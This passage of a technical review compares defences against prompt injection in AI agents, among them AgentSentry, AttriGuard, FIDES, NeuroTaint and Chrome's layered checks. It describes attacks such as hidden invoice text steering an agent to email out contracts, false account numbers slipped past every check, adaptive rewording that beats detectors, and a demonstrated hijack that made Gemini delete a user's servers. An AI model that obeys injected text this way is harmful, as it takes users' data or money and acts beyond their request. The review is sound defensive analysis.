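All three methods were developed around the same benchmark, *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 realistic tasks and 629 attack cases. Each attack case pairs a user's task with an injected one. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the agent works in a simulated office workspace, bank, travel service or Slack (a team chat program), and the benchmark inserts the attack where a stranger's text could naturally appear, such as the body of an email.

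For example, a user might ask for a summary of unread emails, one of which contains instructions to send calendar entries to an outside server. After the run, fixed checks inspect the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed either task, so no language model has to judge the result.

Zhang and colleagues used a later version with 949 attack cases. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max with three families of attack. *Important Instructions* presents the injected text as urgent, *Tool Knowledge* imitates documentation for the agent's tools, and *InjecAgent* places short commands in data fields. They compared AgentSentry with 13 other defences, including text classifiers, lists of permitted tools and TraceAegis.

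The ranges below cover the three models. The attack columns average the three families.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Task completed without attack | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2–38.9% | 40.2–57.7% | 72.2–85.6% | 0% |
| MELON | 1.0–1.9% | 27.8–41.1% | 56.7–74.2% | 14.4–23.7% |
| AttriGuard | 1.5–7.3% | 67.7–74.9% | 71.1–76.3% | 20.6–25.8% |
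| TraceAegis | 1.9–2.8% | 41.6–50.7% | 58.8–66.0% | 34.0–36.1% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 71.7–82.5% | 75.3–80.4% | 2.1–5.2% |

No attack succeeded in 949 cases, but the true success rate could still be as high as 0.39%, and this limit applies only to similar attacks. The false-alarm rates are less certain because they come from only 97 harmless tasks per model. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which had 5 false alarms, the true rate could be almost 12%. Even at a rate of 2–5%, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. False alarms may be less disruptive here than with other detectors because the agent usually continues its task.

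The percentages also suggest that Zhang and colleagues didn't try every family on every task. The figures fit 665 cases for *Important Instructions*, 140 for *Tool Knowledge* and 144 for *InjecAgent*, or 949 in total. The travel and banking sets also have 140 and 144 cases. Each family therefore seems to have been tested on a different kind of task, so the results can't show which family is hardest to stop.

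The other defences did better in their own developers' tests. AttriGuard let no attack through in He and colleagues' main tests, and MELON raised false alarms on 9 of 97 harmless tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 23 here. The versions, attacks and settings differed, so neither set of results is necessarily wrong. AgentSentry's lead also comes from its own developers' tests, and an independent test might well reduce it.

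All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist more of these attacks without an added defence. *AgentDojo* describes its original attacks and defences as relatively simple.

### Longer tasks and running costs

Most AgentDojo attacks take effect within a few steps, so Zhang and colleagues built 96 longer attacks, in which the agent handled 3 to 24 documents or records and the injected text might take effect much later. AgentSentry stopped 85 of them, and the other 11 (11.5%) succeeded. It also intervened in 9 of 96 similar harmless tasks.

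The second alarm rule mattered most when the final email looked legitimate. In 48 of the attacks, half the total, the agent sent the right person a message the user had requested, but with extra material from files it should not have read. Seven of these attacks succeeded against the full system, and 43 succeeded when the researchers turned the second rule off.

The re-runs roughly double the running time. With Qwen3-Max, a harmless AgentDojo task took 38.0 seconds instead of 17.1 and needed 8.0 model calls instead of 4.5. An attacked task took 50.1 seconds instead of 26.4 and needed 9.6 calls instead of 4.5. AttriGuard took 53.2 seconds and needed 7.9 calls on attacked tasks. AgentSentry's four runs don't add four calls at every step because it reuses results where it can, including the action the agent has already proposed.

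### When the user says "do what this email asks"

A re-run can show that an email caused an action, but not whether the user wanted the agent to obey the email. Suppose the user tells the invoice agent to do what a supplier's email asks, and the email asks for a copy of a signed contract. Sending the contract depends on the email, just as it would in an attack. If the audit question identifies the supplier's request as a command, AgentSentry will delete the sentence the user told the agent to follow.

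When MELON's developers tested it with GPT-4o, all nine false alarms involved tasks of this kind, such as carrying out a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms were correct, because anyone who can edit the list can control the agent. They are right about the danger, but MELON still stopped tasks that the user wanted done.

He and colleagues distinguish between partial and full delegation. In partial delegation, a user might tell the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page can legitimately decide between them, but it has no authority to make the agent email Carol, so AttriGuard should still catch that. In full delegation, the user lets a file decide the whole action, so an attacker who can edit the file needs no injection. They consider such cases outside AttriGuard's purpose and removed them from the AgentDojo tests, along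 with attacks that affect only the agent's written answer. These exclusions removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases.

Under AgentSentry's audit question, an ordinary procedure does not count as a command just because it mentions an action. This should protect many legitimate documents, such as a manual the user has asked the agent to follow. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that cleaning can remove a procedure needed for a harmless task, or useful information in the same passage as an attack.

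The researchers also tested 36 harmless tasks built to resemble attacks. AgentSentry intervened in 6 of them, or 17%, well above its rate on AgentDojo. When it cleaned the text every time the audit question revealed a command, without comparing runs, it intervened in 21. Comparing runs therefore prevented most of the unnecessary cleaning.

AgentDojo contains too few delegated tasks to show how these methods would work for an assistant that handles such requests all day. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, would be a better test because it includes helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026). A defence could also ask the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it, as He and colleagues suggest for false alarms in general. With the supplier's email, the user could see the file and the recipient before approving the sending of the contract.

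### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The AgentDojo results above come from fixed tests, in which researchers choose the attacks in advance and use the same ones against every defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and can revise an attack after it fails. Defences that stop nearly all fixed attacks often stop far fewer adaptive ones.

He and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 61 AgentDojo cases and allowed the adaptive attacker up to 200 attempts per case. PIGuard and PromptArmor look for injections in the text itself. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

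| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% |
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% |

With 500 attempts, the rate against MELON rose to 90.2%, while the rate against AttriGuard stayed at 6.6% (4 of 61 cases). With so few cases, the true rate for AttriGuard could be as high as 16%. He and colleagues used a stricter setting for AttriGuard in this test than in their main tests. They also designed both the defence and the attack, so an outside attacker might find weaknesses they missed.

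In all of AttriGuard's failures, the attacker's goal was to make the agent visit a particular website. Visiting a website can be a reasonable part of many tasks, so the agent proposed it even when the retrieved text had little influence. The re-run therefore could not separate the attacker's goal from the user's.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry with 36 attack variants aimed at particular parts of its design. Without a defence, 19 of them worked, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. The two that still worked are 10.5% of the 19, with a wide margin of error, from 1.3% to 33.1%. The test is also weaker than AttriGuard's, because it used a fixed list of variants instead of an attacker who kept revising each one.

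In both cases that got through, the retrieved text supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact. It contained no command for the cleaning step to remove, so the cleaned text was the same as the original and both $L$ and $M$ were 0. A false bank account number in plain view on an invoice would get past AgentSentry for the same reason.

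## Labelling untrusted data while the agent runs

In some defences, the agent's software labels each piece of data by its origin as it arrives, and uses the labels to decide which tool calls to allow. This is called run-time taint tracking, or information-flow control when the labels also cover secrecy. Unlike AgentSentry, these defences do not depend on recognising commands in a document.

Static taint analysis has to allow for any input, but at run time the software can track what the agent has read so far. The agent can therefore act freely on its user's request until it reads untrusted text, when the restrictions begin.

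### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), a group at Microsoft, set out such a system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Each label has two parts: whether the data is trusted, and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For trust levels $t_1$ and $t_2$ and sets of readers $R_1$ and $R_2$,

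$$(t_1, R_1) \sqcup (t_2, R_2) = (t_1 \sqcup t_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2),$$

where $t_1 \sqcup t_2$ is trusted only if both $t_1$ and $t_2$ are. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its context a model used, so everything it writes gets the combined label of the whole context.

Before each tool call, the software can apply two rules. Under the trust rule, a call may proceed only if all the data it was based on is trusted. Under the secrecy rule, data may go only to people allowed to read it. In Costa and colleagues' tests, an email had to satisfy either rule, a payment had to satisfy the trust rule, and adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both. The secrecy rule also blocked any message containing a link from an untrusted source.

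### Labels for the supplier's invoice

The invoice agent's data might have these labels.

| Data | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The supplier's invoice | Untrusted | The company and the supplier |
| The purchase order | Trusted | The company and the supplier |
| The company's contracts | Trusted | The company |

In a normal run, the agent reads the invoice and the purchase order. Its context is now untrusted, and the company and the supplier are allowed to read it. The agent then emails the supplier a payment date. This breaks the trust rule, but the software allows the email because it satisfies the secrecy rule.

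In a hijacked run, the white text makes the agent search for contracts as well. The software allows the search because reading a file sends no data out. But once the contracts are in the agent's context, only the company may read anything the agent writes. When the agent tries to email the contracts to an outside address, the call breaks both rules, so the software blocks it even though it hasn't detected the white text.

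A user might also ask the agent to send a contract to the company's lawyers, which TraceAegis would have trouble distinguishing from theft. If the agent has read nothing untrusted, the trust rule allows the email even though the lawyers are not on the list of readers. Costa and colleagues assume that the user intends such exceptions. But if the agent had read an untrusted invoice earlier in the same conversation, the software would block the email.

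### How FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the context

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, avoids many of these unnecessary blocks by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the agent's actions. It adapts Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern, in which a second model without tools handles untrusted text.

1. A tool returns the invoice, with a label on each field.
2. FIDES stores the untrusted fields in its memory and gives the planning model only their names, such as `#invoice_text`. The context stays trusted.
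3. The planning model can use these names as arguments in later tool calls. FIDES replaces each name with the stored value just before it makes the call.
4. If the agent needs a detail, such as the order number, the planning model can send a question to the second model. The answer goes into another named variable and keeps the untrusted label.
5. If the planning model has to read the text itself to decide what to do, it can open the variable. The context then becomes untrusted, and the trust rule restricts later calls.

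The white text may still mislead the second model, but that model has no tools, so the most it can do is return a wrong answer.

Some decisions depend on a small fact about the hidden text, such as whether the invoice total matches the purchase order. FIDES can force the second model to answer yes or no, and a policy may then let the planning model read the answer without losing its permissions. An attacker could still make the answer wrong, but could not fit an instruction into it. The tests described below did not use this feature.

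### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the stored data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that differ only in their secrets, and let $g$ be the combined effect of the steps the agent took. Then

$$d_1 =_{\text{public}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\text{public}} g(d_2).$$

The proof shows that, for any given series of steps, the data an outsider can observe doesn't depend on the secrets, but the choice of steps can still reveal something about them. If the agent emails a supplier only when a secret budget is large enough, the supplier learns about the budget from whether the email arrives. Preventing this would mean banning almost every outgoing call after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. The proof also doesn't cover clues such as timing.

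The guarantee depends on correct labels and suitable rules. It also assumes that the user, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it does not cover a poisoned tool description.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and the *Tool Knowledge* attack. They counted 152 successful injections against an agent without a defence, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none against FIDES with the rules on. Tool Filter, which has a model remove unneeded tools before the task starts, allowed 20 successful injections.

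AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers excluded them after checking them by hand. For all the defences, they excluded cases where the software had blocked the call, where the rules permitted the action, or where the injection changed only the agent's wording, such as by making it recommend a particular place to visit. FIDES's count of zero successful attacks therefore means that no attack broke the rules, though some attacks that stayed within them could still mislead a user.

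The rules reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed. The last column is calculated from the results for each environment, weighted by its number of tasks.

| Model | Defence | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | All 97 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | Rules without hiding | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 40.8% |
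| GPT-4o | FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 51.7% |
| o1 | None | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| o1 | Rules without hiding | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 45.1% |
| o1 | FIDES | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 61.6% |

FIDES lowered task completion by 30 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 19 with o1, a model trained to reason before answering. Some of GPT-4o's failures came from mistakes such as confusing variable names or opening data it didn't need. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

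Other tasks failed because the rules worked as intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the trust rule forbids a payment once the agent has read the file. Costa and colleagues classify about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the right steps depend on what the agent reads. Even a better model can't complete these tasks if the rules forbid a necessary step.

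### Influence without copied words

An agent might bring a payment forward because it read in an invoice that the supplier is in financial trouble. The agent's email would contain a new date but no words from the invoice. FIDES cautiously treats everything the model writes after reading the invoice as untrusted. A more precise tracker would have to work out whether the invoice affected the date.

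*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tracker that tries to trace three ways outside text can influence an agent. The model may reword the text, choose a different action because of it, or save it in memory and use it in a later session. NeuroTaint examines the records after the run, so it can explain an attack but not stop it.

1. It builds a graph of the tool calls and the data that passed between them. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the data's origin too, and restores it when the agent retrieves the data days later.
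2. For each sensitive call, it looks for outside text in the arguments. It checks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning. It also compares the arguments with small sections of long documents, where a short injection might otherwise get lost.
3. If it finds no match, it replaces the outside text with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call.

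Step 3 resembles AgentSentry's test, but NeuroTaint has a model predict the outcome instead of running the agent's step again.

The researchers built TaintBench, a dataset of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Outside data influences a sensitive call in 200 of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms, a recall of 93.5% and a precision of 92.1%. It found 37 of the 40 cases in which the text changed only the agent's choice of action, and 28 of the 30 that crossed between sessions or agents. The audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each question to the language model in step 3 used about 457 tokens.

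NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios where the output covered the same topic as the outside text without being based on it. It raised only two other false alarms. This could be a serious weakness for research agents, whose sources and reports are usually on the same topic.

Untrusted data can influence an agent without being an attack, so Cai and colleagues had a second model review NeuroTaint's 203 alarms and decide which cases to block. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the second model, the combined system caught 179 of the 200 real cases with no false alarms. But the researchers told the model to treat the benchmark's artificial test markers as unsafe, which made its job easier.

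FIDES found 108 of the 200 real cases in the same test and raised 106 false alarms. I think these results are weak evidence about FIDES as a defence, because the researchers scored it as a detector of influence, although its purpose is to block calls that break a rule. It also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests a problem with how they adapted it. But the researchers are right that labels are lost between sessions unless the memory stores them with the data.

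### Taint tracking in prompt-shield

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a simpler form of run-time tracking for prompt-shield, an open-source injection detector. A wrapper around each piece of text would record its origin and keep that record when the program cuts or joins text. Before a tool call, the software would raise an error if any argument came from an untrusted source without passing through a sanitizer. A model call does more than cut and join text, so the software would also have to label the model's output.

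This is a design sketch that Munirathinam has neither built nor tested. The July 2026 version of the paper separately lists a "Tool-Result Boundary Gate" as one of three design patterns taken from prompt-shield's existing code.

The paper's main experiments tested detectors that examine text. One detector compares the input with known attacks, using a method from biology for matching genetic sequences, and recognises synonyms and inserted words. On a public dataset, it raised the number of attacks found from 1 to 14 of 60 with no new false alarms. On a separate set of 339 harmless prompts designed to resemble attacks, false alarms rose from 3 to 13.

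In another test, that detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but it caught none after an attacker who knew its matching rules reworded them. Another detector, which looks for a change in writing style within a document, caught a similar set of reworded attacks. It caught none once the attacker made them too short for it to analyse. All of prompt-shield's detectors together still caught all 20 of the shortened attacks, so combining different methods helped in this small test.

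### Constraining actions or recognising attacks

An attacker can keep rewording an injection until a detector misses it, but rewording doesn't change where the text came from. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks bypassed a combination of two defences every time and 12 others with similar ease. Results like these are the main argument for constraining what an agent can do.

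*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which goes further than FIDES. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its planning model writes the plan as code, and the plan can't depend on anything the tools return. For the invoice agent, the plan might be to read the invoice, find the purchase order and email the supplier. The white text could affect a value in one of these steps, but it could not add a step that sends out contracts. Like FIDES, CaMeL assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy.

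Kolluri and colleagues, citing FIDES and CaMeL, report that defences of this kind reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. But they argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it assumes both agents work alone, and nobody would let an unprotected agent do that. Products such as GitHub Copilot already ask the user to approve potentially harmful actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the approvals each agent would need on AgentDojo, with o3-mini as the agents' model.

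| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Asks only when a call breaks a rule | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and rules, so that the model can choose steps that comply. On WASP, a benchmark for browsing agents, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. However, the user's tasks in WASP were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither depends on what the page says.

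The comparison is fair for companies that actually require approval for every consequential action. It also assumes that the reviewer would notice an attack, but a tired reviewer may not.

Relying on constraints means that someone has to label the data and write a rule for each tool. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo injection used it. But a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and one wrongly trusted field could let an attack through. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could relabel an untrusted document as trusted after an injection classifier has passed it, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier.

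A permitted action can also have the wrong content. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the second model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. Their rule for payments checked what led to the call but ignored the labels on its arguments. With that rule, FIDES could send money to a false account number from an invoice without the planning model reading the number. A stricter rule could require the account number to come from the company's own supplier records.

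Munirathinam regards detection and constraint as complementary, since a detector scans incoming text for attacks while constraints limit the damage if one gets through. This seems right to me. Constraints are better at preventing theft because they don't depend on recognising an attack, but a detector could warn about a misleading document that violates no constraint.

Tasks that depend on untrusted instructions remain difficult. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a document, which changes its label to trusted. For an email with a ten-item to-do list, one endorsement could replace ten separate approvals. But endorsing the supplier's invoice would also label its white text as trusted, and the user has probably never seen that text.

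## Several checks in one product: the browsing agent in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser has an agent called auto browse, which opens websites, clicks and types for the user. It runs on Google's Gemini model and launched on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* lists reviewing invoices among the agent's uses and reports that only paying subscribers in the United States could use it at launch.

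A browser is a risky place for an agent because the user is often already logged in to email, bank and work accounts. Browsers normally follow the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading content on another. But an agent has to move between sites to be useful, so an injection on one site might cause it to read content on another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), a University of Washington study of seven browsers with agents, found that the browsers limit this access in very different ways. In the least restrictive ones, a malicious site could get around the policy if its injection succeeded.

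Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the checks Google built before the launch. Google trains Gemini on known attacks and tells it to prioritise the user's instructions over anything on a page, but assumes an injection can still mislead the model. According to Chrome's developer guidance, it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself" (quoted in Search Engine Journal, *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*). Google therefore put the other checks outside the model that plans the agent's actions.

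### One task, four checks

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice on a supplier's billing site. A comment on the page contains a hidden instruction to open the user's webmail and forward a contract to an outsider. The attack would face four checks.

1. A classifier scans the page for injections while the planning model works on its next step. If it finds text meant to turn the model against the user's goal, Chrome blocks actions based on that text.
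2. If the planning model proposes opening the webmail site anyway, a gating function checks whether that site is relevant to the task. Webmail has little to do with paying this invoice, so Chrome should refuse to open it.
3. If the agent does reach the webmail site, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic compares each proposed action with the user's goal. Forwarding a contract doesn't help pay an invoice, so the critic should veto it.
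4. Before sending a message, the agent should stop and ask the user.

The second check restricts which sites the agent can access. Google's design has one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Chrome would not show the model content from any other site, such as an advertisement embedded in the page. The first version had only the second list. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still describes limiting the agent to relevant sites but does not mention a separate read-only list. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones, because an attacker can hide stolen data in an address, as in EchoLeak.

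The critic checks behaviour by comparing each action with the user's request, as Meta's AlignmentCheck does. It needs no learned profile, so it can approve a payment to a new supplier on the first day. It receives only metadata about the action and no raw page text. After a veto, the planning model gets feedback, tries again, and can hand control back to the user if it keeps failing.

Because of this isolation, the critic has to judge each action without reading the page's instructions, even when the user has asked the agent to follow them. The page can still affect the critic indirectly, because the planning model reads the page before it proposes an action.

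Chrome uses both fixed rules and a model's judgement to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. It asks before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical sites, and before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model never handles directly. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", since Chrome must first recognise the action as consequential.

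| Check | Type | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Page classifier | Examines content | An injection with unfamiliar wording |
| Limits on sites | Restricts access | An attack that stays on a relevant site |
| Alignment critic | Examines behaviour | A harmful action that appears to serve the user's goal |
| User confirmation | Examines behaviour, then relies on a person | An action Chrome doesn't recognise as sensitive, or one the user approves by mistake |

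A false bank account number on the billing site could get past the first three checks. It contains no command for the classifier to find, the site is the right one, and the user asked for a payment. The user would then have to notice the wrong number when asked to approve the payment.

### Changes and tests since the launch

Bawa (2026) reports in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that by April 2026, Google was adjusting these checks based on real use and had built more sets of attacks to test them. By August, Chrome's history marked pages that the agent had opened in the background, which could help someone investigate an attack. Companies that pay for Chrome's business version can apply their data-protection rules to the agent, and the agent can't open or export data that the employee using it isn't allowed to.

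Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes similar checks for a Gemini agent that runs on the company's servers. That agent's classifiers scan web pages, emails and files before the planning model receives them, so they can keep an injection out of the context. In Chrome, the classifier runs alongside the planning model and can only block what the model does next. Google designed each layer of the cloud agent's defences assuming that another layer might miss something.

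Google built a synthetic web to test auto browse without risk to real sites. When the agent requests an ordinary address, such as YouTube's, the test system sends it to an imitation of the site. Google keeps the real addresses because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. According to Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, engineers can insert an injection at any point in a task, as visible text, an image or a label for screen readers.

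Outside researchers have still got past Chrome's checks. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Michael Bargury, who investigated the Cline incident, and his colleagues at the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers and browser extensions. They hid injections in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. In Chrome, they made Gemini delete servers that a user rented from Amazon, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026). They failed to make it tamper with files on the user's computer and had trouble getting it to open a malicious address.

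Google fixed all the flaws that Zenity reported. Deleting a server is a consequential action, so Chrome should have asked the user to confirm it. SC Media mentions the attack in only one sentence and doesn't say whether Chrome asked, so we can't tell from its report which checks failed.

### Whether the checks miss the same attacks

Adding a second check helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. For two checks, A and B,

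$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses}).$$

Suppose two checks, A and B, each miss 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, A misses 100. Of those 100, only the ones B also misses get past both checks.

| How the misses are related | Of A's 100 misses, B also misses | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1% |
| Partly shared | 50 | 5% |
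| Identical | 100 | 10% |

B misses 100 of the 1,000 attacks in every row, so testing each check separately would not distinguish these cases.

Chrome's checks should miss fewer of the same attacks than two text classifiers would, because they use different evidence. Rewording an injection may get it past the page classifier, but it won't make a webmail site relevant to an invoice. But Google built both the planning model and the critic with Gemini, so the two may make some of the same mistakes about what a user wants. An attacker who can keep trying will also look for attacks that get past every check, which makes such attacks more common than in a fixed set.

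Extra checks can also increase false alarms. If either of two checks can block an action, and each wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, together they will wrongly block between 2% and 4%.

In their accounts for Google, Parker, Bawa and Berschadski give no miss rates for Chrome's checks, separately or together. To measure how often the checks miss the same attacks, Google would have to run one set of attacks through every check, including attacks that an earlier check had already stopped, and record which ones each check missed.

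The GitInject tests provide a little evidence from a different setting. The researchers tried three changes to the workflows separately, and 6, 5 and 3 of nine attacks still got through. If the changes had missed attacks independently of each other, about one attack would have got past all three together, but two did. With only nine attacks, the difference could easily be chance.

Anthropic has published more useful figures for Claude as a browser agent. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and Anthropic measured the share of attacks that succeeded against the model alone and against the model with two generations of safeguards. The last column is calculated from those results.

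| Model | Model alone | With older safeguards | With newer safeguards | Newer safeguards compared with model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 18% |

The newer safeguards cut successful attacks by at least 80% for every model, so they catch many attacks that the model would otherwise follow. The older safeguards helped much less, especially for Opus 4.5, where they cut successful attacks by only 5%. This may be because Opus 4.5 already resisted most of the attacks they could catch.

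These figures still don't measure the overlap, because Anthropic did not report how often the safeguards alone would miss an attack. If the safeguards miss 18% of all attacks, their misses could be independent of Opus 4.5's. If they miss only 5%, they do worse on the attacks that fool the model than on attacks in general. The attacker also adapted its attempts, so the attacks probably differed between columns.

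### Results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Developers test their products in different ways, so their figures can't be used to rank the products. Some developers report the share of individual attempts that succeed, while others report the share of tasks in which at least one of many attempts succeeds.

Attackers' success against Claude Opus 4.6 varied with the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards, according to results VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards.

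Repeated attempts aren't independent either. If they were, a 17.8% chance per attempt would give the attacker an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and near certainty in 200. The lower observed figure suggests some tasks were much harder to attack than others.

These are the main results from newer models and other developers.

| Developer and model | Test and number of attempts | Safeguards | Result |
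|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Included unless the card states otherwise | No successful attacks |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | General injection test by the security company Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Included unless the card states otherwise | 2.0% success, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | All the injection tests in its system card | Extra production safeguards left out of the agent tests | Similar to Opus 5 or better |
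| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services | Not stated in the comparison | A single score, with no results for repeated attempts |
| Google, Gemini 3.x | No published injection test | Not applicable | None |

The Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the general rule about safeguards comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which is a strong result, but the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be almost 3%. The test also doesn't show how the model would respond to other kinds of attack. I think The Decoder's headline goes too far, especially since some of Gray Swan's attacks still succeeded against the same model.

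Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives the comparison with Opus 5. Resisting injections is separate from refusing a user's harmful request. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the card's agent tests. Anthropic has since released two newer models, which it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The OpenAI and Google rows come from a VentureBeat comparison of safety documents from the first half of 2026, so they don't cover later models. Google does measure attack success on Chrome. Parker writes that engineers get a success rate from automated attacks after each change, but he doesn't publish it.

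### False alarms in everyday use

Google's accounts of Chrome don't report how often the checks interrupt harmless tasks, and attack success rates, such as Anthropic's, can't measure this. If attacks are rare, most alarms could be false, as with TraceAegis.

A small error rate can affect many tasks because the critic checks every action. Suppose it wrongly vetoed 1% of harmless actions. In a task with 30 actions, the chance of at least one wrong veto would be

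$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%,$$

if the errors were independent. The planning model might find another way to continue, so not all of these tasks would fail, but many would take longer.

Google also doesn't publish how often Chrome asks for confirmation, or how often users approve an action that came from an injection. The approval rate matters most in the case of the false bank account number, because the user is the last check.
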